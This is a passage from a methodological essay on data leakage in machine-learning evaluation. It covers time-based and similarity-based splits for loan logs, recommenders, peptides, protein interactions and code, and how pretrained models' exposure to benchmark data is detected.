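Case 2 crosses the cut-off. If the whole case went into training, the predictor would learn from steps that the office took during the test period. The test leaves out the predictions after A and AB, because the office would have needed them on 20 and 28 August, before the end of the training data on 31 August. The prediction after ABC counts because it falls on 8 September, and the predictor may use the August steps as input.

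Leaving open cases out of the test would be simpler, but the first days after the cut-off would then contain only new applications with short prefixes, whereas the office is always working on cases at every stage. Step 4 stops the scoring on 1 November to avoid the opposite problem, since no new cases enter the test after that date and only the later steps of older ones remain.

Case 4 is valid, but slower cases from the same weeks are missing. A 60-day case that began on 20 November would finish on 19 January, after the log ends, so a log of completed cases would leave it out. Suppose equal numbers of fast and slow cases begin every day, and fast ones take 10 days and slow ones 50. In the last 60 days of the log, fast cases finish in time if they begin in the first 50 of those days, and slow ones only if they begin in the first 10. Five out of six completed cases from this period would then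 be fast, although the true share is half. A predictor that favours short routes would score too high.

Setting a maximum duration limits how many cases are lost. If the researcher kept even one case that took 300 days, the latest start date would be 6 March, and the researcher would have to drop most of the year's cases.

Another option is to cut case 2 at the cut-off and train on its August steps. For next-step prediction this uses no future information, because the office knew by 1 September that B had followed A. But the case would then be on both sides of the split, and its loan amount might identify it. Cutting also over-represents quick steps in the training data, because a case still waiting for its next step has no label yet. Cutting doesn't work for predicting how long a case will take, because nobody knows at the cut-off when the case will end.

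Ali, Dumas and Milani (2025), in *How Will My Business Process Unfold?*, also train only on cases in which every step had ended by the cut-off. Among the cases that began in August, only the fast ones had finished by 1 September, so the most recent training cases are mostly short. This bias will usually make the predictor worse rather than inflate its score, as the same bias in a test set would. Leaving out all training cases that began less than 60 days before the cut-off would avoid the bias, but the training data would then be older.

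Windows cut from a continuous series need similar care, because a window that straddles the date puts the same values on both sides.

### Checking for repeats

A split by date leaves repeats in place, as it did in the office logs. *SplitLight* (Volodkevich, Anikin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21.5% of plays in the Zvuk music data repeat the song just before. With the same cut-off date, SASRec's NDCG was 0.153 when the researchers removed these immediate repeats and 0.265 when they kept them.

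Researchers can check for this by scoring repeated and new items separately and including a memorising baseline. *Next Period Recommendation Reality Check* (Kolesnikov, Lashinin and colleagues, 2021) did both, using bank customers' card payments to predict which merchants each customer would pay in the following month. The baseline, a list of the customer's most frequent merchants, had a recall of 58.7%. The best of 14 more complex methods, a neural network called RepeatNet, had 59.8%. When only merchants new to the customer counted, RepeatNet's recall fell to 20.7% and another network led with 24.0%.

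Baselines that count how often one item follows another would be useful here too. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation* (2026), a simple graph method had the best recall on five of six data sets even when the data were split at a single global date.

### Separating leakage from real change

A score usually falls when researchers replace leave-one-out with a global date, but they can't attribute the whole fall to leakage. According to *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), a global date comes closest to real use but can make the training and test data very different. Volodkevich and colleagues compared the two splits for SASRec, using each user's last event as the test in both:

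| Data set | Leave-one-out | Global date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty products | 0.057 | 0.035 | −39% |
| Diginetica (shop clicks) | 0.166 | 0.144 | −13% |
| Dressipi (fashion shop clicks) | 0.132 | 0.134 | +2% |
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | 0.186 | 0.091 | −51% |
| MovieLens, 20 million ratings | 0.160 | 0.084 | −48% |
| Zvuk (music) | 0.259 | 0.153 | −41% |

Leakage doesn't seem to explain all of the drop in score when the data are split by time. If it did, the score should fall most where the largest share of test events is affected. On Diginetica, 89% of the leave-one-out test events showed leakage, yet the score fell by only 13%. The score halved on the smaller MovieLens set, but the test period there covers 76% of the timeline, because most of the ratings date from its beginning. Much of that drop could come from changing tastes and from testing on different users.

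To isolate leakage, a researcher can train the same model on two sets of equal size and test it on the same events each time. One set contains only events from before the test events, and the other replaces some of these with later events. Any consistent difference in accuracy then comes from when the training events happened, not how many there are. This would also remove the main ambiguity in the experiment by Ji and colleagues.

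Another comparison helps show whether the data have really changed over time. The researcher trains a model on data up to the cut-off and scores it on each of the following months. For each month, the researcher also scores a model retrained on the same amount of data, ending just before that month. If only the older model gets worse, its training data have gone out of date. If both get worse, the later months are probably harder to predict.

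New users and items should be counted separately. When the Diginetica data was split at a global date, every test user was new, because its sessions last only minutes. On Dressipi, about a third of the test answers were items absent from training, and including them lowered SASRec's score from 0.134 to 0.097. A low score may therefore mean that the model can't handle new items, even if it predicts familiar ones well.

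Timestamps in a log can also be wrong or too coarse. In the smaller MovieLens set, 53% of ratings share a timestamp with another rating by the same user, so their true order is unknown. Shuffling these tied ratings lowered the leave-one-out score by 9.5%. Sun adds that MovieLens records when people rated a film, not when they watched it. Counting the ties before splitting is easy and shows whether the log has a meaningful order.

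### Testing on more than one period

A single cut-off gives only one test period, which may be unusual. A loan office that tests only on December will learn little about how well its predictor works in spring. Ji and colleagues add that a short test period may contain too few events, while behaviour may change during a long one.

Repeating the split at different cut-off dates shows how much the result depends on the date. Kolesnikov and colleagues used two test months for their smallest data set and six for each of the other two, and retuned every model for each month. Researchers should publish the score for each period as well as the average, because scores can differ widely between periods, as they did in Gurov's study of code.

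The periods are not independent, since each new training set may contain most of the previous one. Six monthly scores therefore carry less information than scores from six unrelated logs. Retraining for every period also multiplies the computation. If that is too much, a researcher can use fewer dates spread over the year, which is still better than using a single month that may not be typical.

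## Splitting by similarity

In collections of proteins, RNA or program code, many items are modified copies of one another, and their dates do not reliably show which ones. A protein first described this year may closely resemble one known for decades. A similarity split keeps similar items on the same side, so that no test item closely resembles a training item.

### Relatives and edited copies

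A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each of the 20 common kinds. A peptide is a short chain of amino acids, and RNA is a chain built from four other kinds of unit. Evolution changes these chains a little at a time, so related chains are usually similar but not identical, and they often do the same job. Drug researchers also create related chains, often by starting from a peptide that works and varying a few of its amino acids (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *PepBenchmark*). Two peptides in the benchmark's antifungal data have 34 amino acids each and differ at only three positions.

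Exact matching counts two similar sequences as different inputs, even when the label of one is a good guess for the other. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a lookup table would fail on the test sequence, but a nearest-neighbour baseline, which returns the label of the most similar training item, would probably succeed. It is therefore the natural memorising baseline for data in which inputs rarely repeat exactly.

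To find out how much near-duplicates add to a score, Zhang and colleagues took nine older data sets and removed peptides more than 90% similar to another. They trained a random forest on each data set before and after the removal. The AUC fell on all nine, but by very different amounts. For peptides that destroy red blood cells, 47% of the positive examples were redundant, and the AUC fell from 0.805 to 0.665. For antimicrobial peptides, 37% were redundant, but the AUC fell only from 0.977 to 0.962. The share of near-duplicates is therefore a poor guide to how much they inflate a score. Some of the drop may also come from having fewer training examples.

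### Splitting six sequences

A similarity split takes five steps:

1. Choose a measure of similarity between two items.
2. Link every pair whose similarity reaches a threshold.
3. Treat all items that are connected by links, directly or through other items, as one group.
4. Put each group entirely in training or entirely in test.
5. Find the most similar training item for each test item, and check that none reaches the threshold.

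This example uses six invented peptides of ten amino acids each. The similarity measure is identity, the share of positions with the same letter, and the threshold is 70%.

| Peptide | Sequence | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | KLAKLAGKLV | 2 (80%) |
| 2 | KLAKLAGKIF | 1 (80%) and 3 (80%) |
| 3 | RWAKLAGKIF | 2 (80%) |
| 4 | GDSWTPEHNC | 5 (90%) |
| 5 | GDSWTPEHNY | 4 (90%) |
| 6 | MFQRVYCTDS | none |

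Peptides 1 and 3 are 60% identical, and the remaining pairs have no matching positions. The links produce three groups: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}. Peptides 1 and 3 belong together even though their identity is below the threshold, because each must be on the same side of the split as peptide 2. If peptides 4 and 5 form the test set, the highest identity between a test peptide and a training peptide is 0%.

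Real sequences differ in length, so programs align them before comparing them, leaving gaps where one has letters that the other lacks. For RNA, *A Comprehensive Benchmark for RNA 3D Structure-Function Modeling* (Wyss, Mallet and colleagues, 2025) also compares three-dimensional shapes. Comparing every pair in a large collection is slow, since 11,000 sequences make about 60 million pairs. Popular programs therefore take shortcuts that can leave similar items on opposite sides of the split.

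One shortcut is to compare each new sequence only with a representative of each existing cluster. CD-HIT, a widely used program, takes the sequences from longest to shortest. A sequence joins a cluster if it is similar enough to the representative, and otherwise starts a new cluster. The six peptides are equally long, so suppose the program takes them in the order of the table. Peptide 1 becomes a representative, and peptide 2 joins its cluster. Peptide 3 is only 60% identical to peptide 1, so it starts its own cluster, and the program never compares it with peptide 2. A split along these clusters could put peptide 2 in training and peptide 3 in test, although they are 80% identical. If peptide 2 had come first, peptides 1 and 3 would both have joined its cluster.

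For *SafeBench-Seq*, a benchmark for telling toxins from harmless proteins, Khan (2025) clustered the proteins with CD-HIT at 40% identity and assumed that proteins in different clusters are at most 40% identical. But CD-HIT compares each protein only with cluster representatives, which does not guarantee this for the other members. Some test proteins may therefore be more than 40% identical to training proteins, and Step 5 would find them.

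Connected groups avoid this problem but can grow too large. If peptide 3 resembles a seventh peptide, which resembles an eighth, the chain may include most of the collection, and no reasonable split is possible. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, address this with a program that divides a large group into parts with many links inside them and few between them. After the split, the program deletes every training item still linked to a test item. In the example, it could cut the first group between peptides 2 and 3, put 3 in the test set and delete 2. Peptide 1 could stay in training because it is only 60% identical to 3.

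### How stricter splits change the scores

Lavertu and colleagues tested their program on 11,059 peptides with known potency against the bacterium *E. coli*, measured as the lowest concentration that stops the bacteria from growing. An existing protein language model turned each peptide into 960 numbers. A linear model and a small neural network then used these numbers to predict the logarithm of that concentration.

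The researchers compared a random split, a split along clusters from the program MMseqs2, and a split with Refnd. Both programs used a threshold of 50% identity. Because Refnd deletes some peptides, they reduced the training sets of the other two splits to the same size. They repeated everything ten times and measured the correlation between predicted and measured potency, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no linear relation:

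| Split | Linear model | Neural network | Network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 | 0.065 |
| MMseqs2 clusters | 0.553 | 0.575 | 0.022 |
| Refnd | 0.516 | 0.505 | −0.011 |

Both models scored highest with the random split and lowest with Refnd in all ten repetitions. A researcher using the random split would choose the network, but the strict split gives no reason to prefer it. The MMseqs2 split still left many test peptides with a training peptide above the 50% threshold. Lavertu and colleagues attribute this to similar pairs that its fast search missed. Refnd's search is also approximate, and it left a few such test peptides.

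The results suggest that the network's lead came from relatives in the training set, but another comparison in the study makes this less certain. Within one random split, the researchers evaluated both models separately on close and distant test peptides. On the 1,494 peptides with a training peptide at least 80% identical, the linear model scored 0.631 and the network 0.729. On the 231 whose nearest training peptide was at most 50% identical, they scored 0.448 and 0.498. The network's lead of 0.050 on the distant peptides may be chance, because with so few peptides each correlation has a standard error of about 0.05. If the lead is real, relatives explain only part of the network's advantage.

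A similarity split doesn't always lower scores this much. Khan used 854 proteins, half of them toxins, and compared a random split with a split along the CD-HIT clusters. The AUC of the best model, a random forest, fell from 0.953 to 0.919. Khan reports a loss of 4 to 8 percentage points in the text, but the paper's table shows losses of only 3.0 to 3.4 points for the three models. The random forest's 95% confidence intervals (0.917 to 0.979 for the random split and 0.866 to 0.961 for the cluster split) overlap, so the true loss may be even smaller. The collection also had few related proteins to separate. The 854 proteins formed 597 clusters, so at least 340 were alone in their cluster.

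Screening proteins for toxins requires a low false alarm rate. At a rate of 1%, the share of toxins that the random forest detected fell from 26.7% to 12.1%. The clustered test set contained only 146 proteins, too few to show reliably that this loss is much more serious. If about half of them were harmless, a single false alarm would put the rate at 1.4%, so the result depends on the one or two harmless proteins that the model scored as most likely to be toxins.

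Researchers can also reduce the leakage from a random split by removing near-duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it. Wyss and colleagues did this for most of their seven RNA tasks, keeping only the structure with the best resolution from each cluster. A random split then inflated the scores on only some of the tasks. For one task, finding where a drug molecule can bind, they repeated the comparison without removing near-duplicates, and the gap between the random split and the similarity splits became much larger.

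Removing near-duplicates also keeps one item from counting many times in the score. A similarity split may put a hundred copies of an item in the test set, which causes no leakage but gives that item a hundred times the weight of a unique one. However, small differences between relatives can be informative, so Zhang and colleagues keep near-duplicates when the task is to predict a measured quantity such as potency, and rely on the split to prevent leakage.

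### Short motifs that clustering misses

Two sequences can differ at most positions and still share a short stretch that predicts their activity. If designers insert the same five amino acids into two otherwise unrelated peptides, each 25 amino acids long, the two may match at only 20% of their positions. Clustering at a 30% identity threshold would not link them, but a model could learn that those five amino acids usually indicate an active peptide.

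Zhang and colleagues look for such stretches, or motifs, of three or five amino acids. They use a statistical test to find motifs much more common in active peptides than in inactive ones, then group all peptides that share one. They cluster the remaining peptides by overall similarity. They call the result a hybrid split.

They did this because, surprisingly, models scored higher on some data sets with a split along MMseqs2 clusters than with a random split. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shared motifs. Motifs can explain why clustering didn't lower the scores, but not why the scores rose, because a random split also leaves the same motifs on both sides. The rise could also be due to chance, since one of these data sets has only 664 active peptides and a test set of one-tenth would contain about 66 of them.

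Whether using a motif is a shortcut is also debatable. If the motif makes the peptides work, a model that recognises it has learned something useful. A hybrid split measures whether the model can also find active peptides with other motifs, which is a harder task. Zhang and colleagues say they put all the peptides with common motifs in the training set for their main experiments. The test set therefore lacks the motifs most typical of active peptides, even though a drug researcher's next candidates may well contain them.

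With the hybrid split, the models' average AUC on 22 data sets ranged from 0.621 to 0.815. The best model was a protein language model with extra training on short peptides. A random forest that used only a list of chemical fragments reached 0.792, so most of the performance did not require a language model.

No split can fix poorly chosen inactive examples. In two of the older data sets, the inactive peptides had clearly different lengths from the active ones, so a model could partly tell them apart by length, however carefully the researchers kept related peptides on the same side of the split.

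### Pairs in which either partner can leak

Most proteins work by binding to others, and testing every pair in a laboratory is impractical. The reported accuracy of published neural networks that predict which pairs interact is typically 95% to 99%. A random split of the pairs leaves most individual proteins in both the training and test sets, as in the older data sets that Park and Marcotte examined.

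Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024), in *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, retrained six of these networks on seven data sets. They divided all the proteins of a species into two blocks, with as little similarity between the blocks as possible. Each pair then had both proteins in block 0, both in block 1, or one in each. When the networks were trained on pairs within block 0 and tested on pairs within block 1, they performed at or near chance.

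This training set was only about half as large as the original one, but its size does not explain the collapse. The researchers also trained the networks on the mixed pairs, a set of about the same size, and tested them on pairs within one block. The results were mostly good because test proteins could now occur in training with other partners.

A model can profit from knowing a single protein because some proteins appear almost only in interacting pairs and others almost only in non-interacting ones. In the data set HUANG, 87% of the interacting test pairs and 86% of the non-interacting ones contained a protein that gave away the answer in this manner. A model that gets all of these right and guesses the rest would reach

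accuracy = 0.865 + 0.135 ÷ 2 = 93.25%

A network using this shortcut would not need to know anything about how the two proteins fit together. To test whether networks use it, Bernett and colleagues shuffled the interactions in the training set. Each protein kept about the same number of partners, but the partners were arbitrary. Accuracy on the real test pairs fell only slightly for most methods, and the highest was still 97%.

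HUANG is an extreme case because its makers chose the non-interacting pairs without considering how often each protein occurred in the interacting ones. Bernett and colleagues therefore built a new data set in which proteins have about as many non-interacting partners as interacting ones. They split it so that no protein occurs in more than one part and similarity between the parts is low. The best method they tested reached 56% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

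Those models scored this low because they had learned little that carried over to new proteins, not because the task was impossible. In *Deep learning models for unbiased sequence-based PPI prediction plateau*, Reim, Hartebrodt and colleagues (2025) used the same data set but gave similar networks better inputs, which were numbers from the protein language model ESM-2. One of the earlier networks rose from about 53% to 63%. Networks with very different designs all stopped at about 65%, which suggests that the inputs mattered more than the design. This would have been hard to see with a random split, on which nearly every method scored above 90%.

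Even this data set still has related proteins on both sides of the split. The *Addendum* (2026) to the paper on DataSAIL, a program that searches for the split with the least similarity between its parts, measured the remaining leakage. On the program's scale, the data set of Bernett and colleagues scored 0.364 and DataSAIL's own split scored 0.047. DataSAIL is designed to minimize this score, so its lower result is expected, but the leakage left in the Bernett data set may still account for part of the 65%.

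The same difficulty appears when one partner is a peptide. Zhang and colleagues kept similar proteins on the same side of the split and tested 12 ways of representing the peptides. The AUC ranged from 0.514 to 0.613, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

### Copied source code

Programmers copy files from other projects and then edit them. Two copies may differ only in their comments, a few settings or the version of the file, so exact matching misses them. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, compared files by the names and fixed values that occur in them. Two files count as near-duplicates if they pass two tests:

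- The Jaccard similarity of their sets of names and values is above 0.8.
- The same similarity is above 0.7 when repeated names and values count each time.

For example, if two files each contain 25 distinct names and values and share 23 of them, their Jaccard similarity is 23 ÷ 27 = 0.85, which passes the first test. Allamanis also grouped two files together if both matched a third, as in the example with six peptides. He checked 200 of the pairs by hand, and all were true copies.

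He applied this rule to ten public collections of code, most of them used to train and test models that complete or summarise programs. Their makers had already tried to remove exact copies. If a random 60% of the files were used for training, between 5.7% and 77.8% of the test files, depending on the collection, would still have a near-duplicate in the training set. The highest figure was for a collection in which each item is a single function instead of a whole file.

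Keeping each project on one side of the split only partly prevents leakage, because programmers also copy code between projects. In a collection of about 1.9 million Java files, splitting by project lowered the share of test files with a near-duplicate in training from 24.1% to 8.9%. Code can also be related without being similar, as with Gurov's lines from a single commit.

Allamanis reports that duplicates sometimes inflated scores by up to 100%, which means the score was twice as high as on data without duplicates. By the formula for the seen share, if 24.1% of the test files have near-duplicates in training, overall accuracy can be double the accuracy on the other files only if the model is about five times as accurate on the near-duplicates. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, this is possible only when the task is so hard that accuracy on new code is below about 20%.

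Whether copies belong in the test set depends on what the model is for. An autocomplete tool rarely has to predict copied code, because programmers paste it in whole, but a tool that makes deliberately obscured programs readable will routinely process copied libraries. Allamanis therefore advises researchers to decide which code the tool will work on before they remove any copies.

### Choosing a threshold and paying for it

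Most thresholds are conventions. The protein and peptide studies above split at 30%, 40% or 50% identity, but these percentages are not fully comparable because identity depends on which sequence's length it is measured against. If a peptide of 10 amino acids occurs unchanged inside one of 20, their identity is 100% relative to the shorter peptide and 50% relative to the longer. Wyss and colleagues also warn that thresholds for sequence and for shape have different meanings.

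Zhang and colleagues chose 30% because this threshold left the fewest peptides without a cluster. This doesn't show how dissimilar two peptides must be before the label of one stops helping to predict the label of the other. For peptides with unusual building blocks, they linked only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.95 on a chemical measure. A random forest then reached an average AUC of 0.959 on four data sets. The score may be this high partly because the threshold allowed similar peptides on both sides of the split, and partly because a generative model had produced the inactive peptides, which could make them easy to recognise.

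A researcher can check the threshold on the data by measuring how often the labels of two items agree at each level of similarity. If agreement falls to the level of random pairs below 40% identity, a 40% threshold blocks most of what a nearest-neighbour baseline could exploit. If labels still agree more often than in random pairs at 30%, the threshold should be lower.

Lavertu and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold based on the intended use instead. The researcher collects a sample of the items the model will be used on and measures how similar each is to its nearest training item. The researcher then sets the threshold so that the test items are about as similar to the training set as this sample is. Like the adaptive method for testing maps, this is meant to keep the test from being harder or easier than real use.

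A strict threshold also removes data. Refnd deleted a fifth of the collection, leaving about 8,870 peptides on average in the training, validation and test sets combined. Small collections leave very little to test on. Three of the RNA tasks have test sets of only 30, 33 and 44 items. The 44-item task is to recognise the type of molecule that fits a binding site. The baseline model scored 0.65 on it with a standard deviation of 0.12 over three runs, so a benchmark this small can't distinguish between two good models.

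Groups of unequal size make the split harder to balance. When Khan held out 20% of the clusters, the test set contained only 17% of the proteins. With larger families the imbalance can be much worse, and one family may supply most of the test set. The score then mainly reflects how well the model handles that family. Wyss and colleagues use an optimisation program to combine clusters so that each part has the intended size and a similar mix of labels. Lavertu and colleagues repeated the split ten times with different groups in the test set, which shows how much the score depends on which families are in it.

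If nobody knows how similar future items will be to the training data, researchers can publish scores at several similarity thresholds. Wyss and colleagues did this for binding site prediction, and the score fell as the threshold became stricter. Readers can then use the score for the threshold that best matches their own data.

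## Models whose training data are hidden or too large to check

A split by time or similarity works only if the researcher controls all the data the model learns from. Many current predictors start from a pretrained model, which a company or research group has already trained on a very large collection of text, code or time series. This pretraining corpus may contain the benchmark. Suppose the loan office put its log online in 2020, and a researcher now trains a language model on the older cases and tests it on the newer ones. The pretraining corpus may have included the newer cases, even though the researcher split the log correctly by time. The language models that Weytjens and Weber fine-tuned on office logs are less exposed to this problem because they received the steps through new input layers, not as text.

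Outsiders often can't check whether a model was trained on test data, because many developers keep their corpora secret, but there is reason to suspect leakage. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that every major language model they had tested had learned in detail the contents of standard test data from Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions.

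### Searching an open corpus

A few developers publish their corpora, which researchers can search for test items. Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*, looked for items from 83 software benchmarks in the corpus of StarCoder, a family of language models for code. There were about 1.7 trillion pairs of items to compare, so they used MinHash, which gives each item a short list of numbers chosen so that similar items are likely to share some. They then calculated the Jaccard similarity only for pairs with matching numbers, and flagged 6,643 pairs above 0.7. Two experienced programmers checked each flagged pair, counting exact copies and code with the same logic but different names.

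The average leak rate was low, at 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. But the corpus contained all of QuixBugs, 55.7% of BigCloneBench, 10.8% of APPS and 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified.

Even a leak of a tenth can matter. On APPS, a set of programming problems, StarCoder-7B solved 4.9 times as large a share of the leaked problems as of the others. If that ratio holds for the whole benchmark, then

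overall score ÷ score on the other problems = 0.108 × 4.9 + 0.892 = 1.42

The leaked problems would raise the score by 42%. Some of that increase may come from differences in difficulty rather than memorization, since problems that people often copy and discuss online may also be easier.

The human check removes false matches but can't find copies that the program missed, so these leak rates are minimums. They also apply only to StarCoder's corpus. Leak rates may be much higher for a model trained on a later or larger collection.

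Copies are harder to find in tables, where the same records can appear under other column names. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, examined Tabula-8B, a language model trained on about four million tables to predict missing values in new ones. Its developers had acknowledged that up to a third of their benchmark tables might be in the training corpus, but expected this to have little effect. Gorla and Puduppully searched the corpus for the data sets on which the model scored highest, looking for distinctive names, combinations of values, and associations that would solve the task without the record itself. The model scored 99.6% on a data set about women in the American labour force, and they found that data set's test examples word for word in the corpus.

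An association learned in training can help a model as much as a memorized copy of the test data. If the task is to name the weekday of a workout and the table gives its date, a model that has learned the calendar can answer without having seen that workout. Removing duplicate rows would not prevent this. Whether it should count as leakage depends on what the test result is used to claim. The model does know the calendar, but its correct answers aren't evidence that it can find patterns in an unfamiliar table.

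The search covered only top-scoring data sets, so it can't show how much leakage explains their success. If low-scoring data sets turned up in the corpus just as often, something else would have to explain the difference in scores. The study's comparison with a simple baseline, which always gives the most common answer, is more informative. Tabula-8B failed to beat this baseline on 65 of 165 data sets. Its median advantage was 2.5 percentage points on yes-or-no questions and −0.3 on questions with several categories, but 32.6 when it had to say in which quarter of the range a number fell. Eleven of its 20 best results were for stock prices in this last format, where other columns can nearly determine the answer.

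Forecasters sometimes compare lists of data sets instead of searching the data. *TS-ICL* (2026) cites overlap rates found this way for fev-bench, a collection of forecasting tasks. The pretraining data of Moirai-2.0 overlap with 28% of the tasks, those of TimesFM-2.5 with 10%, and those of two other models with 0% and 1%. The paper left Moirai-2.0 and TimesFM-2.5 out of its main comparison. Comparing lists misses data sets that the developers didn't document and copies under another name.

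### Questioning the model

When the training data are hidden, researchers can try to prompt the model to reproduce the test material. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with a benchmark of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects, where a model must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task and its official solution, and had it prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. Because GPT-5's prompts could reveal the answer, another model checked the strongest cases for hints.

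All three models reproduced the original fix or exact task details for some of the 500 tasks. Gemini 3 Flash gave the changed line and its line numbers when given little more than a task's identifier. This is strong evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how many points the exposure added. Failure to reproduce a fix would be only weak evidence against exposure, because a model can benefit from a solution that it can't repeat word for word.

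The benchmark's faulty tests also hint at leakage. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the benchmark. Some tests required a name that the task description never mentioned. A model without inside knowledge would rarely pass the faulty tasks, so it could score at most about 84%, and the best published score had reached 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one, it recalled a project's release notes, which named the parameter that the hidden tests required.

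OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where no model recited a complete fix. A few months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too, so it was not a sound test despite having less leakage.

Statistical membership tests look for subtler signs that a model was trained on an item, such as unusually high confidence on it. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) reviews work showing that these tests barely beat guessing on large language models in most settings, partly because a model is trained on each item only about once. Some methods that don't use the model at all do better than published tests, because items inside and outside the corpus differ in other ways, such as their date.

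### Comparing old and new items

A model that has memorised old test items should do worse on new ones of the same kind. To make this comparison, researchers need to know when the model's training data end, which many developers don't disclose. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), on predicting how strongly prices fluctuate, instead uses the date a model's weights file last changed. The model can't have learned from anything later, so the researchers compare its accuracy on data from before and after that date.

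The trouble is that new items may also be harder. A simple rule that has no memory of the test can help correct for this:

possible effect of leakage = advantage over the rule on old items − advantage over the rule on new items

Suppose a pretrained model's error is 20% below the rule's on old data and 12% below it on new data. Leakage could account for up to 8 percentage points of the old advantage, if the model would otherwise have kept the same lead. That assumption fails if, for example, markets have become calmer and there is less for the model to predict.

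*How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* compares series inside and outside the corpus over the same years, which avoids the change of period. After adjustment for difficulty, the gap linked to being in the corpus was below about 5% of the model's cross-entropy, or below 5.2% to 5.7% if the calculation allows for similarities between nearby measuring stations. This suggests that memory of individual series adds little to such forecasts. The finding doesn't carry over to text, because in an experiment the paper cites, a single copy of a test set in the training data improved a language model's predictions on that set.

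### Testing on data newer than the model

Data that did not exist when a model was released can't have been in its training data. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested six pretrained forecasters using only data from 2026, by which time all six had been released. They compared these with four classical methods and three models they trained on each data set. The classical methods included the seasonal naive rule, which repeats the value from the previous cycle, such as the same day last week, and Theta, which extends a series' trend.

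The table gives the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is the forecast error divided by the naive rule's average error on the earlier data. Lower is better. The last column compares the best pretrained model with the best classical method.

| Data | Best classical method | Best model trained on the data set | Best pretrained model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.689 | 25.8% |
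| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1.499 | 1.202 | 1.073 | 28.4% |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.620 | 16.9% |
| Weather, hourly | 1.191 | 1.093 | 1.043 | 12.5% |
| Air quality, hourly | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 | 12.6% |
| Electricity, hourly | 1.045 | 1.227 | 1.155 | −10.6% |
| Exchange rates, daily | 2.405 | 2.539 | 2.390 | not significant |

Pretrained models therefore had a clear advantage over classical methods in five of the seven groups, and they could not have memorised the answers. On exchange rates, the test could not distinguish any of the 13 methods from the naive rule. On electricity, Theta came first, but its lead over the best pretrained models could have been due to chance. On air quality, the best pretrained model was only about 1% better than a stronger baseline, a network trained on the air quality data.

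Part of the remaining advantage may come from pretraining on similar data. Wikipedia page views up to late 2023 make up most of the TimesFM models' training corpus, and the largest gains were on Wikipedia page views. Page views might also suit pretrained models in general, so Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six models against each other on every series. On average, the two TimesFM models placed 0.53 ranks better than the three Chronos models on Wikipedia, but only 0.09 ranks better on everything else. The effect is modest and comes from only one corpus, so another difference between the two model families could explain it.

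Such familiarity is a legitimate benefit for a user who wants to forecast Wikipedia traffic, but it is a problem when the score is supposed to show that a model can forecast any kind of series. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi argue that a benchmark for that claim must hold out whole domains as well as dates, which requires developers to disclose what is in their corpora. The study also started all forecasts on the same date, so it can't show how much the ranking varies from month to month.

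Even when the test data are newer than the model, researchers can still see the outcomes before they choose its settings. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of how much carbon Nordic electricity production emits, separates testing on newer data from forecasting before the outcomes are known. One part uses only hours after the models' release, but the researchers computed those forecasts when the true values were already available. In the other part, a scheduled program issues each four-day forecast within hours of its starting point, before most of the period has happened.

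*TS-Arena* (2025) requires participants to submit forecasts before the true values exist, and the platform has run over 5,000 rounds on 186 energy series. Participants therefore can't copy the answers or choose settings in hindsight, though their models may still have been trained on energy data. Forecasting is well suited to such tests because real series continuously supply new data, as *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) points out. In many other fields, building a new test set takes months, and the set starts to become less useful as soon as developers can train on it.

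### Testing on private text

A company can also test its models on material that it has never published. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reported how well the company's base models, which have only been pretrained, predict its own code. A model reads the code in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of "I really like chocolate", where the model is scored on the probability it assigned to "chocolate" after the first three words. The score, called log-perplexity, is the cross-entropy used for office logs, here the average negative logarithm of the probabilities assigned to the tokens that came next, so a lower score is better.

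In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. They excluded OpenAI's internal model.

Testing on private code avoids several problems. The code should be absent from collections of public web pages, and no forum discusses its solutions. OpenAI runs the test itself, so it doesn't have to send the code to another company. The measure also needs no separate answer key, so it avoids the faulty tests that made the coding benchmarks unreliable.

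Testing on held-out private code can still allow leakage. Outsiders have to trust that the code stayed out of training. Private code also resembles public code, since programmers use the same libraries and copy from the same places. The held-out files may also have near-duplicates elsewhere in the company's codebase. If OpenAI trained on those other files, a lower score would partly reflect familiarity with its own code. Testing the same models on private text from an unrelated company would help check for this.

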